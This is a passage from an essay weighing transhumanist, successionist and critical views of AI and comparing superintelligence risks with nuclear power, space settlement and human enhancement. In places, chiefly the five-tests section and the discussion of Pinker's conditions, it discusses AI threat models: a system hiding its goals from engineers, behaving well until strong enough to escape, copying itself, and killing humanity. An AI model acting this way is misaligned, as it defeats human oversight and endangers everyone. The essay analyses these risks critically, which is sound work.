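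Good evidence supports a common origin. Yudkowsky first set out to hasten superintelligence, and Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding, and played an important part in the decision to start OpenAI. Torres also has first-hand knowledge of the movement, having belonged to it from 2009 to 2019.

But people with a common origin can want opposite things now. Yudkowsky asks governments to shut down the work that Altman's company does, so the two men would give a government contradictory advice about whether to allow the next model, even if they hope for the same distant future. The argument also explains how the race started better than why it continues. Torres acknowledges in *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026) that profit has become a significant motive since the release of ChatGPT in 2022. If every transhumanist in the industry resigned,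 the companies would still have investors who expected a return.

The link to eugenics is a weaker objection. Ronald Fisher, whose theorem the founders of e/acc borrowed, was a eugenicist, but he also invented many standard statistical methods that scientists rightly still use. Transhumanists reply that the old eugenicists had governments sterilise people against their will, whereas Bostrom's FAQ condemns such coercion and defends parents' freedom to choose.

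In *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, Vilaça (2026) complains that Torres uses the word "eugenics" to discredit opponents before answering them. Vilaça had co-written a paper arguing that if human extinction were imminent and irreversible, creating artificial successors that carried on some human value would be better than doing nothing. Vilaça objects that Torres associated this last resort with "digital eugenics", and also accuses Torres of attributing the views of a few people to whole movements and of relying on just two texts by Bostrom to represent transhumanists. Globaia's guide to the 2024 paper does include the caveat that not everyone associated with these movements holds all the views described.

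### Why Torres thinks coexistence is implausible

Another argument from Torres doesn't depend on history. It begins with a distinction explained in Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*. "Terminal extinction" would mean that *Homo sapiens* disappeared forever. "Final extinction" would mean that it also left no successors, such as posthumans. Torres thinks that transhumanists who warn of human extinction mean only the final kind, while most of their listeners assume they mean the terminal kind.

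Bostrom's definition of existential risk refers to intelligent life from Earth and not to one species, so it is ambiguous about whether our own species has to survive. But transhumanists are open about their hopes. In Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres quotes a public 2024 report in which MIRI wrote that never building smarter-than-human systems would be "tragic". Someone who has read only a book warning that everyone will die could still be surprised to learn what the people who wrote it hope for.

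Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, then argues roughly as follows:

1. Transhumanists want to create posthumans or become posthumans themselves.
2. Posthumans would be so much more capable than ordinary humans that they would run the world.
3. Ordinary humans would then be useless to them, and would consume resources that posthumans could use for other purposes.
4. Beings that are useless and costly to those in power do not survive for long.
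5. Ordinary humans would therefore die out soon after posthumans took over.

Torres calls the hope that humans and posthumans will live side by side the "coexistence view", and the wish for posthumans to replace humanity the "replacement view". Torres argues that the coexistence view would lead to replacement in practice, whatever its supporters want. Torres also describes an attitude between the two, "extinction neutralism", which is indifference to whether ordinary humans survive once posthumans exist. The transhumanist Ben Goertzel, for example, has suggested that some "legacy humans" might persist, and Torres imagines them living like gorillas in a zoo.

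Many transhumanists would accept the first three steps, or something close to them, so the argument depends mainly on the fourth. The history of the horse gives it some support. As engines took over their work, the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about three million by 1960. Losing their economic value was disastrous for horses, but they didn't die out, because people still liked them. Unlike horses, which owned nothing and had no votes, ordinary humans would enter a posthuman age owning almost everything. Societies also already spend a lot to support many people who will never work again.

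Posthumans might also have to give up very little to keep ordinary humans alive. The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Torres expects posthumans to surround the Sun with machines that collect nearly all its energy. They could then leave the Earth its sunlight and lose less than a billionth of their supply. The danger would be greater earlier, when posthumans still lived on Earth and competed with people for land and electricity.

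Yudkowsky argued in a 2024 essay that a superintelligence with no concern for people would not spare the Earth even a little sunlight, because it would have some use for it. He compared it to the billionaire Bernard Arnault, then worth about $170 billion, who would not hand a stranger $77 merely because that was as small a fraction of his wealth as the Earth's share is of the Sun's light. But if posthumans cared about ordinary humans even slightly, they would easily accept giving up so little.

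The fourth step is therefore plausible if posthumans are indifferent to humans, but much less so if they care about them. Coexistence requires posthumans who care, and AI safety researchers attempt something similar when they try to give an AI good goals. Torres doubts that anyone can succeed, and quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who says that permanently guaranteeing the safety of a system that keeps rewriting itself is like building a perpetual motion machine. This is an objection to building superintelligence at all, but it does not apply to a person who takes an anti-ageing drug and lives to 300.

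Torres could strengthen the fourth step by arguing that even a small yearly risk accumulates. Suppose that posthumans treat ordinary humans well, but each year there is a 0.1% chance that they permanently stop. The chance that they stop at some point is about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. Anyone who hopes for lasting coexistence must therefore expect the yearly chance to fall. But Torres predicts that ordinary humans would last no more than "a brief moment", and a small yearly risk doesn't support the prediction that they would disappear so quickly.

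Ordinary humans might also dwindle without anyone harming them. If a tenth of each generation became posthuman and the rest had just enough children to replace themselves, the number of ordinary humans would fall to about 12% of its starting level after 20 generations and 0.5% after 50. Torres would count the end of this process as terminal extinction, while a transhumanist would see it only as the result of choices made by billions of people.

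Torres writes that humanity would die out whether people built a controllable superintelligence or an uncontrollable one, and that "the outcome is the same either way". Yet in a 2025 article, Torres distinguished the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, and concluded that nearly everyone, including most supporters of extinction, would regard the mass murder of humanity as extremely bad. By that standard, the two outcomes would differ greatly if only one involved killing eight billion people.

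Torres has evidence that Yudkowsky, a prominent campaigner, does not put the survival of the species first. Yudkowsky has said that if sacrificing all of humanity were the only reliable way to create superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun, "I would ultimately make that trade-off", though he added that humanity does not face this choice. On another occasion he said that he was not worried about being replaced by a better organism, but that the organism "won't be better". In a third conversation, however, he saw a case for the coexistence view, at least for people already alive, which would let them have eternal youth and refuse any brain upgrades.

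Torres agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone, though Torres thinks superintelligence is a long way off. All three want to stop its development, but only Torres wants the ban to be permanent. The blogger Scott Alexander, a leading Rationalist, also opposes a permanent ban. He says in an open letter that it would condemn humanity to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave" (quoted in Torres 2026, *Would the Singularity Foment War?*).

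### Conservative and religious critics

Steve Bannon, formerly Donald Trump's chief strategist, opposes both superintelligence and transhumanism. His programme, *War Room*, has a transhumanism editor, Joe Allen, author of the 2023 book *Dark Aeon: Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*. Allen regards transhumanism as a rival religion that promises immortality through machines and puts technology in the place of God. Bannon, a populist, also fears that a few technology billionaires would use AI to rule everyone else.

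These critics reject the first step of Torres's argument, so they do not need the fourth. If it is wrong to remake human nature, becoming posthuman would be wrong even if posthumans and ordinary humans lived in peace forever. Their objection therefore applies to much milder forms of transhumanism, such as brain implants that improve a healthy person's memory. It is harder to defend in medicine, because a drug that slowed ageing would also prevent many diseases that nearly everyone wants to cure.

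The political scientist Francis Fukuyama made a secular version of the case in 2004, when *Foreign Policy* asked several writers to name the world's most dangerous idea and he chose transhumanism. He argued that equal rights depend on the belief that all people share a human essence that matters more than their differences. He worried that if some people became vastly more capable, they might claim greater rights, and that the poor would be least able to keep up. Bostrom replied that humans and posthumans could both have dignity, and that societies have already extended equal rights to groups they once excluded.

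Present law supports Bostrom to some extent, since a genius has no more votes than anyone else. But the intellectual differences between people are small compared with those between people and posthumans as Bostrom defines them. No country gives chimpanzees the vote, and the gap between posthumans and humans could be as large as the gap between humans and chimpanzees.

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova*, a 2025 document on AI, states that a person's worth depends on a dignity that comes from being made in God's image, not on skills or achievements. Anyone who believes this has an answer to the claim that useless people have no right to the resources they consume. But the belief would protect ordinary humans in a posthuman world only if posthumans shared it. It also allows some kinds of enhancement, and some Christians call themselves transhumanists.

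In October 2025 Bannon and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely and strong public support. A transhumanist who hopes scientists will eventually reach that consensus can endorse such a ban alongside a conservative who hopes the public will never support developing superintelligence.

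The two groups might quarrel long before anyone considered lifting the ban. Yudkowsky and Soares hope people would use the extra time to enhance human intelligence, because smarter researchers might be able to make superintelligence safe. Allen would see this as stopping one transhumanist project to pursue another.

### Successionism

Successionists don't necessarily see replacement by AI as a catastrophe. According to a Vox definition that Torres quotes, they regard AI as "our rightful heir" and would hand the world over to it even if humanity went extinct. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress quoted in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), objects to this view and wants AI to be "a tool that allows human flourishing".

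Torres considers the term "successionism" misleading because it draws attention away from other transhumanists who also expect ordinary humans to disappear. Many of them reject successionism because they want to become posthuman themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds, rather than be displaced by separate machines. Altman, for example, has argued that people must merge with machines to survive the arrival of superintelligence.

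The roboticist Hans Moravec put forward an early version of successionism in *Mind Children* (1988). He thought of intelligent robots as humanity's offspring, and expected people to fade away like aged parents while the robots sought their own fortunes. An important difference is that children don't cause their parents' deaths, and the family still includes human beings after the parents die.

The economist Robin Hanson argues that people who fear the strange values of future AIs are really afraid of the future. A medieval peasant would find much of modern life appalling, and people in a thousand years might appal us even without AI. Hanson therefore regards machine minds as descendants too. His argument is a good reply to people who demand that the future share their opinions, but less convincing to those who ask only that future beings be capable of joy and affection. Our biological descendants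 would inherit much of the human brain, which has probably limited how far values can drift. An AI trained on human writing inherits many human ideas but may not inherit the feelings behind them.

In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on how machines learn from rewards, argued that AIs or augmented humans will inevitably succeed us, and suggested that people could take pride in AIs as their offspring. He gave four reasons for thinking succession inevitable: no single authority speaks for humanity, researchers will work out how intelligence functions, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. But campaigners for a treaty are trying to change the first of these. Even if succession were inevitable, that would not make it good, just as death is inevitable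 but few people welcome it. And if augmented humans can be the successors, Sutton's argument does not show that machines must take over.

The philosopher Derek Shiller argues that people should "engineer our extinction" if the same resources could support artificial creatures with better lives (quoted in Torres 2025, *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*). If the energy needed for one human life could sustain a thousand equally good artificial lives, anyone who simply adds up welfare on the impersonal view should prefer the artificial lives. The person-affecting view favors the humans, because only they already exist. A transhumanist who wants superintelligence to save living people from old age therefore has no reason to accept Shiller's argument.

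Shiller's argument also depends on artificial creatures being conscious. If they felt nothing, humanity would have given up everything of value for machines that only appeared to enjoy themselves. And once a civilisation could use all the Sun's energy, removing humanity would increase its resources by less than a billionth. Only someone who gave no special weight to existing people would consider so small a gain a reason for extinction.

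Other successionists care more about the quality of the successor. In June 2025 Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held a symposium in a San Francisco mansion on what he calls a "Worthy Successor", an AI so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future of life. He says the audience included researchers from all the leading Western laboratories. Torres infers from such events, and from the views of powerful people in the industry, that support for human extinction is close to the mainstream in Silicon Valley. But people can attend a symposium without agreeing with its host, and no survey seems to show how common the view is.

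Torres also quotes Larry Page, a cofounder of Google, as calling digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. The wording is from the physicist Max Tegmark, who was summarising Page's side of an argument with Elon Musk. Tegmark recalls that Page accused Musk of "specieism" for favouring humans over digital minds.

Musk was an unlikely person for successionists to place their hopes in at the time. According to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, he posted in August 2014 that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the operating system. *Superinteligencias futuras* (Alvy 2015, in Spanish) reports that the rest of the post said this unfortunately seemed more and more likely.

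On 5 October 2026 Musk returned to the comparison much more cheerfully, writing that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus concluded that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines, and Dean Ball of OpenAI also thought Musk was talking about a successor species. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported that Musk still had concerns about AI safety.

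One sentence is weak evidence of a philosophy, and Musk didn't write that humans should die. A computer normally keeps its bootloader after starting up but doesn't use it again until the next restart. Taken literally, the comparison suggests that people would survive without mattering much, which is closer to what Torres calls extinction neutralism than to a wish for extinction. Even so, Musk now describes an outcome he once hoped to avoid as a success.

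Successionists can take existential risk seriously too. Someone who wants a worthy successor to humanity has good reason to fear an AI that kills everyone and then fills the universe with something worthless, and might support the same safety research as Yudkowsky. But this is little comfort to people who want to survive, because a successionist would consider the research a success even if a worthy AI replaced them.

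### What separates enhancement from replacement

Few people object to glasses or vaccines, and few would welcome an AI that killed everyone, but the cases in between are difficult. To distinguish enhancing humanity from replacing it, it helps to ask whether people consent, whether the same individuals continue to exist, whether their values survive, and whether people who refuse enhancement keep their place in society.

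| Change | Consent | Same individuals | Human values | Place of unenhanced people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drug that stops ageing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Secure if people can refuse it |
| Enhancement over many generations | Adults only | Probably, within each lifetime | Probably, but they may drift | Needs protection |
| Voluntary uploading | Yes | Disputed | At first | Needs protection |
| Handing government to benevolent AIs | Perhaps from a majority | Yes | If the AIs share them | Safe but powerless |
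| Faggella's worthy successor | Not from everyone | No | Some, if the design works | Lost |
| Takeover by an indifferent AI | No | No | No | Lost |

People who consent to their own enhancement are not replacing anyone, but the choice is less free if employers stop hiring those who refuse. Children can't consent to being enhanced, though transhumanists can reply that no child consents to its genes, enhanced or not. Yudkowsky has questioned whether it would be ethical to have ordinary children once transhuman children were possible, and compared doing so to deliberately having a disabled child. Torres's charge of eugenics is strongest here, because a society that agreed with Yudkowsky might put heavy pressure on parents. The charge applies much more to transhumanists who think enhancement is a duty than to those who defend a parent's right to refuse it.

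No individual can consent to the replacement of everyone else. Torres claims that practically all of the world's 8.3 billion people oppose handing the world to superintelligence or other digital beings. That is surely an exaggeration, but nearly two thirds of American adults in a Future of Life Institute poll published in 2025 thought that superhuman AI should not be built until it is provably safe, or should never be built. Torres suggests that trying to impose a posthuman future could provoke a war.

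Personal continuity matters most for uploading. Torres argues that an upload could not be the person who was uploaded, because two copies could run at once, one in France and one in China, and nobody can be in two places at once. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci calls uploading a sophisticated and expensive form of suicide. If he is right, it would be mass suicide if everyone freely chose to upload, even if the uploads had memories of being human.

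Some transhumanists accept the philosopher Derek Parfit's reply to similar puzzles. He thought that what matters in survival is that a person's memories, character and intentions continue, and that this could happen even if two people continued them and neither was strictly identical to the original. Moravec described a more gradual procedure, in which a robot surgeon replaced a conscious patient's brain one layer at a time. Gradual replacement makes it harder to say when the patient died, but somebody could still copy the finished program, so Torres's puzzle remains. None of this affects transhumanists who want longer lives in biological bodies. Thiel, for instance, told Douthat that he would rather keep his body than become a program.

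Even if future minds share our values, they may have replaced humans rather than enhanced them. A transhumanist who asks only that future minds be kind, conscious and happy has no reason to object if such minds replace everyone, and is effectively a successionist. Yudkowsky's remark about sacrificing humanity comes close to this position. Kurzweil and More are less likely to adopt it, because they mainly hope that existing people will live much longer.

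Unenhanced people could also survive but lose their place in society. According to Torres, *AI 2040*, a proposal for reaching superintelligence safely, proposes that humanity willingly hand all power to trustworthy AIs. Nobody would have to die, but people would depend on the AIs' continued goodwill. Bostrom wants a society that respects the choice to remain unenhanced, which would require more than tolerance at the start. Before posthumans became powerful, while ordinary humans could still refuse to proceed, they might insist on land, income and a veto over changes to their own communities. These guarantees would last only as long as posthumans chose to honour them, unless ordinary humans could still enforce them.

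## Whether AI differs from nuclear power, space settlement and human enhancement

A transhumanist who wants enhanced people but not superintelligent machines needs reasons for fearing the machines that don't apply equally to the people. Optimists who support reactors and Mars settlements likewise need reasons specific to AI. Pointing out that AI could go badly wrong isn't enough, because reactors have melted down, space rockets share much of their technology with missiles, and a more intelligent person could design a more lethal virus.

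### Five tests

People who treat AI as an exception usually rely on some mixture of five tests. One is the size of the worst case. Yudkowsky and Soares use it when they accept the deaths from London's coal smoke but not a machine that would kill everyone. So does Vitalik Buterin, who cofounded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now* (Roberts, 2023) reports that he endorses much of Andreessen's manifesto and calls expansion to the planets and stars "deeply good", but wants more caution about AI. His reason is that even a nuclear war would probably leave survivors who could rebuild, whereas a hostile superintelligence might leave none.

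Another test is whether people can undo the damage. Bostrom's definition of existential risk depends on this. He also argued in 2002 that we cannot deal with existential risks by trial and error, so it matters whether society can learn from small failures before a large one. Flying became safe largely because investigators studied each crash, and no crash threatened society as a whole.

Joy's warning about self-replicating machines and organisms suggests testing whether a technology's harm stays local. The remaining test is whether the technology acts on its own. A reactor can overheat, but it will not try to stop its operators from shutting it down.

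The superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares expect fails all five. It could kill everyone, leaving nobody to repair the damage. People might learn little from small failures, because a system that behaved well while too weak to escape might behave differently once it was strong enough. A superintelligence could also copy itself to any computer it could reach, and it would pursue its goals without waiting for instructions.

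The tests measure how bad a failure could be, not how likely it is. Nielsen mentions a cheap recipe for making a large black hole on the Earth's surface, which would do very badly on most of the tests, but he doesn't worry about it because he finds it implausible. Anyone who uses the tests to argue against superintelligence still has to show that people could build it and would struggle to control it.

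Some technologies other than AI also fail the tests. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life. Immune systems might not recognise such bacteria, which would spread by themselves and could be impossible to recall. An optimist who applies the tests fairly should also oppose creating mirror bacteria.

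### Nuclear power

Reactors are much safer than their reputation suggests. Our World in Data, a research group based in Oxford, estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, oil 18, gas 3, hydropower 1.3 and nuclear power 0.03, counting both accidents and air pollution. A terawatt-hour is roughly what 150,000 Europeans use in a year, so a town of that size would lose about 25 people a year if it ran on coal and one every 33 years or so if it ran on nuclear power.

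The worst reactor accident, at Chernobyl in 1986, killed about 30 workers and firefighters within a few months. The World Health Organization estimated that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people could eventually die from the radiation, and some estimates for a wider population go as high as 60,000. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the Japanese government attributed one death to radiation and more than 2,000 to the hardships of the evacuation. The deadliest accident in electricity generation was the 1975 collapse of the Banqiao dam in China, which killed somewhere between 26,000 and 240,000 people.

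The figure of 0.03 relies on a low estimate of deaths from Chernobyl, but nuclear power would still be far safer than coal with a much higher one. The world's reactors have generated roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours. If Chernobyl killed 60,000 people, the rate would be about 0.6 deaths per terawatt-hour, a fortieth of the rate for coal.

The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths since 1971 by replacing fossil fuels, mainly coal. If countries would otherwise have built gas plants, the number would be closer to 200,000, still well above even the high estimates of deaths from reactor accidents.

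A meltdown passes most of the tests. It cannot kill everyone, and the contamination fades, though parts of the land around Chernobyl will stay unsafe for a very long time. Engineers changed the design and operation of reactors after each major accident. The harm weakens with distance but isn't strictly local, since fallout from Chernobyl kept some Welsh sheep farms under restrictions until 2012.

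Weapons are a much harder problem for supporters of nuclear power. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactors or for bombs. Reactor fuel is about 4% uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily, and bomb material is about 90%. Reaching 4% takes about three quarters of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. Used fuel also contains plutonium. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

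Nuclear war does far worse than a meltdown on the tests. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine after soot blocked the sunlight. Other researchers expect less soot. But if five billion is right, an increase of 0.04 percentage points in the total chance of such a war would cancel the benefit of the 1.84 million lives that nuclear power saved.

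Political scientists disagree about how much civilian nuclear power contributes to the spread of weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries that received civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes. Nicholas Miller argued in 2017 that nuclear energy programmes rarely lead to weapons, partly because they make a secret weapons programme easier to detect and sanctions more costly. About 30 countries have power reactors and nine have nuclear weapons, including Israel and North Korea, which built theirs without a nuclear power industry. Reactors have also helped to destroy weapons, since American power stations burned fuel made from the uranium in about 20,000 Russian warheads between 1993 and 2013.

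An optimist can therefore support reactors without supporting every part of the nuclear industry in every country. A new reactor in France, which has had the bomb since 1960, adds almost nothing to the spread of weapons, but an enrichment plant in a country tempted to build a bomb could add a lot. Most supporters of nuclear power accept international inspections for this reason. They can hardly object in principle to inspecting data centres, although they may doubt that the danger is comparable.

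### Space settlement

Musk and many other supporters of space settlement argue that a species living on two planets could survive the loss of one. The value of a second planet depends on what might destroy the Earth. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six. He put the risk from AI at one in ten, from engineered pandemics at one in 30, from nuclear war at one in 1,000 and from all natural hazards together at one in 10,000. Asteroids feature in most popular versions of the argument, but on these estimates they account for very little of the risk, and a settlement would be useful mainly for surviving a pandemic.

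A Mars settlement would also have to survive without supplies from Earth. If it still imported its medicines and computer chips, the settlers might outlive everyone else by only a few years. Isolated shelters on Earth could provide some of the same protection much sooner and at far lower cost.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that settling space on a large scale would make extinction more likely. Rockets that carry settlers can carry weapons, and a civilisation that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro raised the asteroid worry in 1994. An impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs happens about once in 100 million years, which is a one-in-a-million chance per century. So if the ability to steer large asteroids added more than a one-in-a-million chance per century of a deliberate impact,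 it would do more harm than good.

Deudney also expects distant settlements to grow apart from Earth politically and eventually biologically. They might become rivals with no government above them, and nobody could easily inspect them for technologies Earth had banned. He would postpone colonisation and use space mainly to help Earth, for example by monitoring its environment and verifying arms control.

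This danger depends on settlements large enough to fight. A few thousand people on Mars, struggling to grow food, would threaten nobody, and the months of travel between planets would give each side time to respond to an attack. But a settlement that small would also be a poor refuge, because it would need its own industry to outlive the Earth. A settlement with its own industry could become the independent power that Deudney fears.

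Even a self-sufficient colony would probably offer little protection from a hostile superintelligence. *Vanity Fair* reported in 2017 that Musk had once described Mars to Demis Hassabis, a cofounder of the AI company DeepMind, as a refuge in case AI turned on humanity. Hassabis replied that the AI would follow people there. It might not need a spacecraft, because a radio signal reaches Mars in three to 22 minutes and the AI might use one to attack the computers that settlers would depend on for their air. Buterin, though enthusiastic about the planets, also warned in 2023 that Mars might not be safe.

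A colony could still help if the AI lacked the means or motive to leave Earth, or if it destroyed itself along with everyone there. A colony could also protect people from a pandemic that terrorists started with an AI's help. But on Ord's figures, about 60% of the total existential risk comes from AI that nobody controls. So someone who wants to settle Mars to protect humanity should worry about AI more than most people do.

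### Human enhancement

Enhancement is more awkward for a consistent optimist, because greater intelligence is what many people fear in a machine. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that making people cleverer without making them morally better would increase the risk of catastrophe. They observed that harming people is easier than helping them. A driver can kill a dozen pedestrians in a few seconds, but hardly ever has the chance to save a dozen. Science increases the power to harm and to help, and cleverer people would advance science faster. Eventually a small group, or even one person, might be able to kill everyone.

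Enhancement that let more people destroy humanity would be dangerous even if nearly everyone were decent. Suppose that one person in ten million, or about 830 people worldwide, wants to destroy humanity, and that one in 100,000 is able to. If the desire and the ability are unrelated, the chance that at least one person has both is about 0.8%. If enhancement gives the ability to one person in 1,000, the chance rises to about 56%.

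Persson and Savulescu concluded that people urgently need moral enhancement, which might include drugs or genetic changes that strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They developed the argument in *Unfit for the Future* (2012) and applied it to climate change as well as terrorism. They argue that human moral psychology evolved in small groups and copes badly with harm to strangers and future generations.

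The philosopher John Harris replied that people become morally better mainly through reasoning, so cognitive enhancement is partly moral enhancement. He also feared that a treatment that made wrongdoing impossible would take away the freedom that gives good behaviour its value. Persson and Savulescu answered that people who reliably do right because they care about others are no less free than anyone else. People who do well on intelligence tests commit fewer violent crimes on average, which gives Harris some support, but that offers little reassurance if one exception could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

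Elizabeth Fenton, a bioethicist, pointed out in 2010 that moral enhancement is a difficult scientific problem. If researchers need greater intelligence to solve it, holding back cognitive enhancement would also hold back moral enhancement. Enhanced people could also design better vaccines and detectors. If defences improved at the same rate as weapons, the 56% in the calculation would be too high.

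Nielsen applies a similar worry to brain–computer interfaces, devices that connect a person's nervous system to a machine. Some transhumanists hope these devices would help people keep up with superintelligence. Nielsen accepts that they might help against an AI that nobody controls, but thinks they may also increase the danger by creating new means of misuse. In his view, the danger depends more on how much power a technology gives than on whether a human or a machine uses that power. An obedient superintelligence could do enormous damage on behalf of a dictator or a doomsday cult, and so could a sufficiently enhanced dictator.

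The best reason to treat enhancement differently is that its present forms are weak and slow. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing among ten embryos by genetic score would raise a child's IQ by about 2.5 points. That child would take some 20 years to grow up, whereas a company can copy a trained AI thousands of times in an afternoon. Enhanced children would also still have human brains and families and need sleep, and society would have decades to notice if they grew up to be dangerous.

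A transhumanist who fears superintelligence should also fear the more radical enhancement projects, such as fast uploads of human minds to computers, for most of the same reasons. If an upload ran a thousand times faster than a human brain, it could copy itself, work without rest and outmanoeuvre everyone else. It would start with a human being's values, which is a real advantage over an AI, but some human beings have had terrible values.

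### How the technologies compare

| Technology | Worst case | Can people reverse it? | Do small failures teach enough? | Does harm stay local? | Does it act on its own? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactors | Tens of thousands of deaths | Mostly, over decades | Yes | Mostly regional | No |
| Nuclear weapons | Billions of deaths | Perhaps, over centuries | Only partly | No | No |
| A small Mars settlement | Death of the settlers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
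| Many independent settlements | Extinction, if Deudney is right | Hardly | Only partly | No | No, but rival powers would |
| Modest enhancement | Catastrophic misuse by a few people | The enhancement, mostly | Mostly | Usually | Only as people do |
| Fast uploads | Extinction or permanent tyranny | Perhaps not | Uncertain | No | Yes |
| Superintelligence, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect it | Extinction | No | Little | No | Yes |

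Optimists can apply the same tests to all these technologies and support reactors, small settlements and modest enhancement while opposing superintelligence. They have more trouble with the bolder hopes in the table. Someone who wants uploads and an interplanetary civilisation has to explain why the risks are worth taking, or accept that these projects, like superintelligence, should wait until people know how to make them safe.

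### AI as a normal technology

The bottom row describes a machine that nobody has built, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that the description makes sense. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, sets out their alternative. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool, that people can and should stay in control of it, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They still think a normal technology can be important, since they count electricity and the internet as examples.

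Their main argument is that three stages each limit how fast AI can affect the economy and society: the invention of new AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. They therefore expect the effects to take decades. If they are right, AI does well on the test of learning from small failures, because society will see many of them before it relies on AI for anything vital. They also expect human work to consist increasingly of controlling AI, which would limit how far it acts on its own.

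Narayanan and Kapoor present this as their median outcome and put no probabilities on the alternatives. The essay therefore disagrees less than it first appears to with people who fear AI. Someone who accepts the 14% average risk that PauseAI quotes also expects AI to turn out well in the median case. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor also advise against drastic measures, arguing that these would make things much worse if AI proves to be normal. To judge that advice, a government would have to know how likely AI is not to be normal, which it can't work out from the median. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true, which may be right but is no reason to think the essay false.

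By November 2026 they put more emphasis on rapid progress. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan to measure progress towards it. But they see a growing gap between open-ended tasks and tasks where success is easy to check. They say AI has improved very fast on the second kind. When they had AI agents try to do original AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

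Kapoor and colleagues still think that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how quickly AI affects the world. AI may discover drugs quickly, for example, but clinical trials take years, and they want to make those trials faster. They also say that heads of AI companies and some of the industry's harshest critics both mistakenly assume that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle. They would put more effort into helping society withstand attacks and accidents, whatever AI systems do.

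This weakens the argument for rushing to build superintelligence because of the deaths it might prevent. If trials and hospitals are the bottleneck, launching a year earlier would save fewer people than Bostrom's model assumes. Such delays are less reassuring about the dangers, because a company has to wait for a regulator before selling a drug, but an escaped AI or a criminal releasing a virus would not.

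### Pinker's chain of conditions

The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to the extinction scenarios themselves. He has also supported nuclear power and argued that people exaggerate its dangers, so he is at least similarly sceptical about the dangers of both technologies. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) starts with AI 2027, a 2025 forecast that Scott Alexander helped to write. In one of its endings, a superintelligence infects almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three.

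Pinker's essay then lists what would have to happen for AI to kill everyone:

1. People build an AI with superhuman powers of invention.
2. It acquires a goal, or an intermediate goal, of killing every human being.
3. It hides this from its engineers and escapes their control.
4. It obtains the physical means to kill over eight billion people, including those on remote islands and in submarines.
5. It overcomes resistance from governments, armies, health services and other AI systems.
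6. It carries out the whole plan without a serious mistake in an unpredictable world.

For the total to reach 30%, each of the six conditions would need a probability of about 82%, because 0.82⁶ is about 0.30. If each had a probability of 50%, the total would be 1.6%.

The arithmetic is right but easy to misuse, because each probability has to assume that the earlier conditions have been met. Hiding a plan from engineers may seem unlikely in general, but it is much less unlikely for an AI that is better than any human at almost everything. Some of the conditions are also unnecessary. An AI could kill everyone as a side effect, as people have wiped out many species without meaning to, and it could make many mistakes if it had time to correct them.

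Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that superintelligence could pose an existential risk even if no AI rebels, and that many people wrongly conclude there is no such risk because they find rebellion implausible. If a person ordered an obedient AI to make a devastating weapon, the AI would not need a murderous goal of its own or have anything to hide from its user.

People who fear AI have also used Pinker's method of breaking the story into steps. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the case for catastrophe from power-seeking AI into six steps and gave them probabilities between 40% and 95%, which multiplied to about 5%. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%. The method therefore gives good reason to doubt Yudkowsky's near-certainty, and perhaps Alexander's 30%, but not to call the whole danger negligible.

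Pinker's other main objection is that most of the doom scenarios treat intelligence as a quantity of power that rises from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. In September, Pinker (2026) called these scenarios "preposterous" in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

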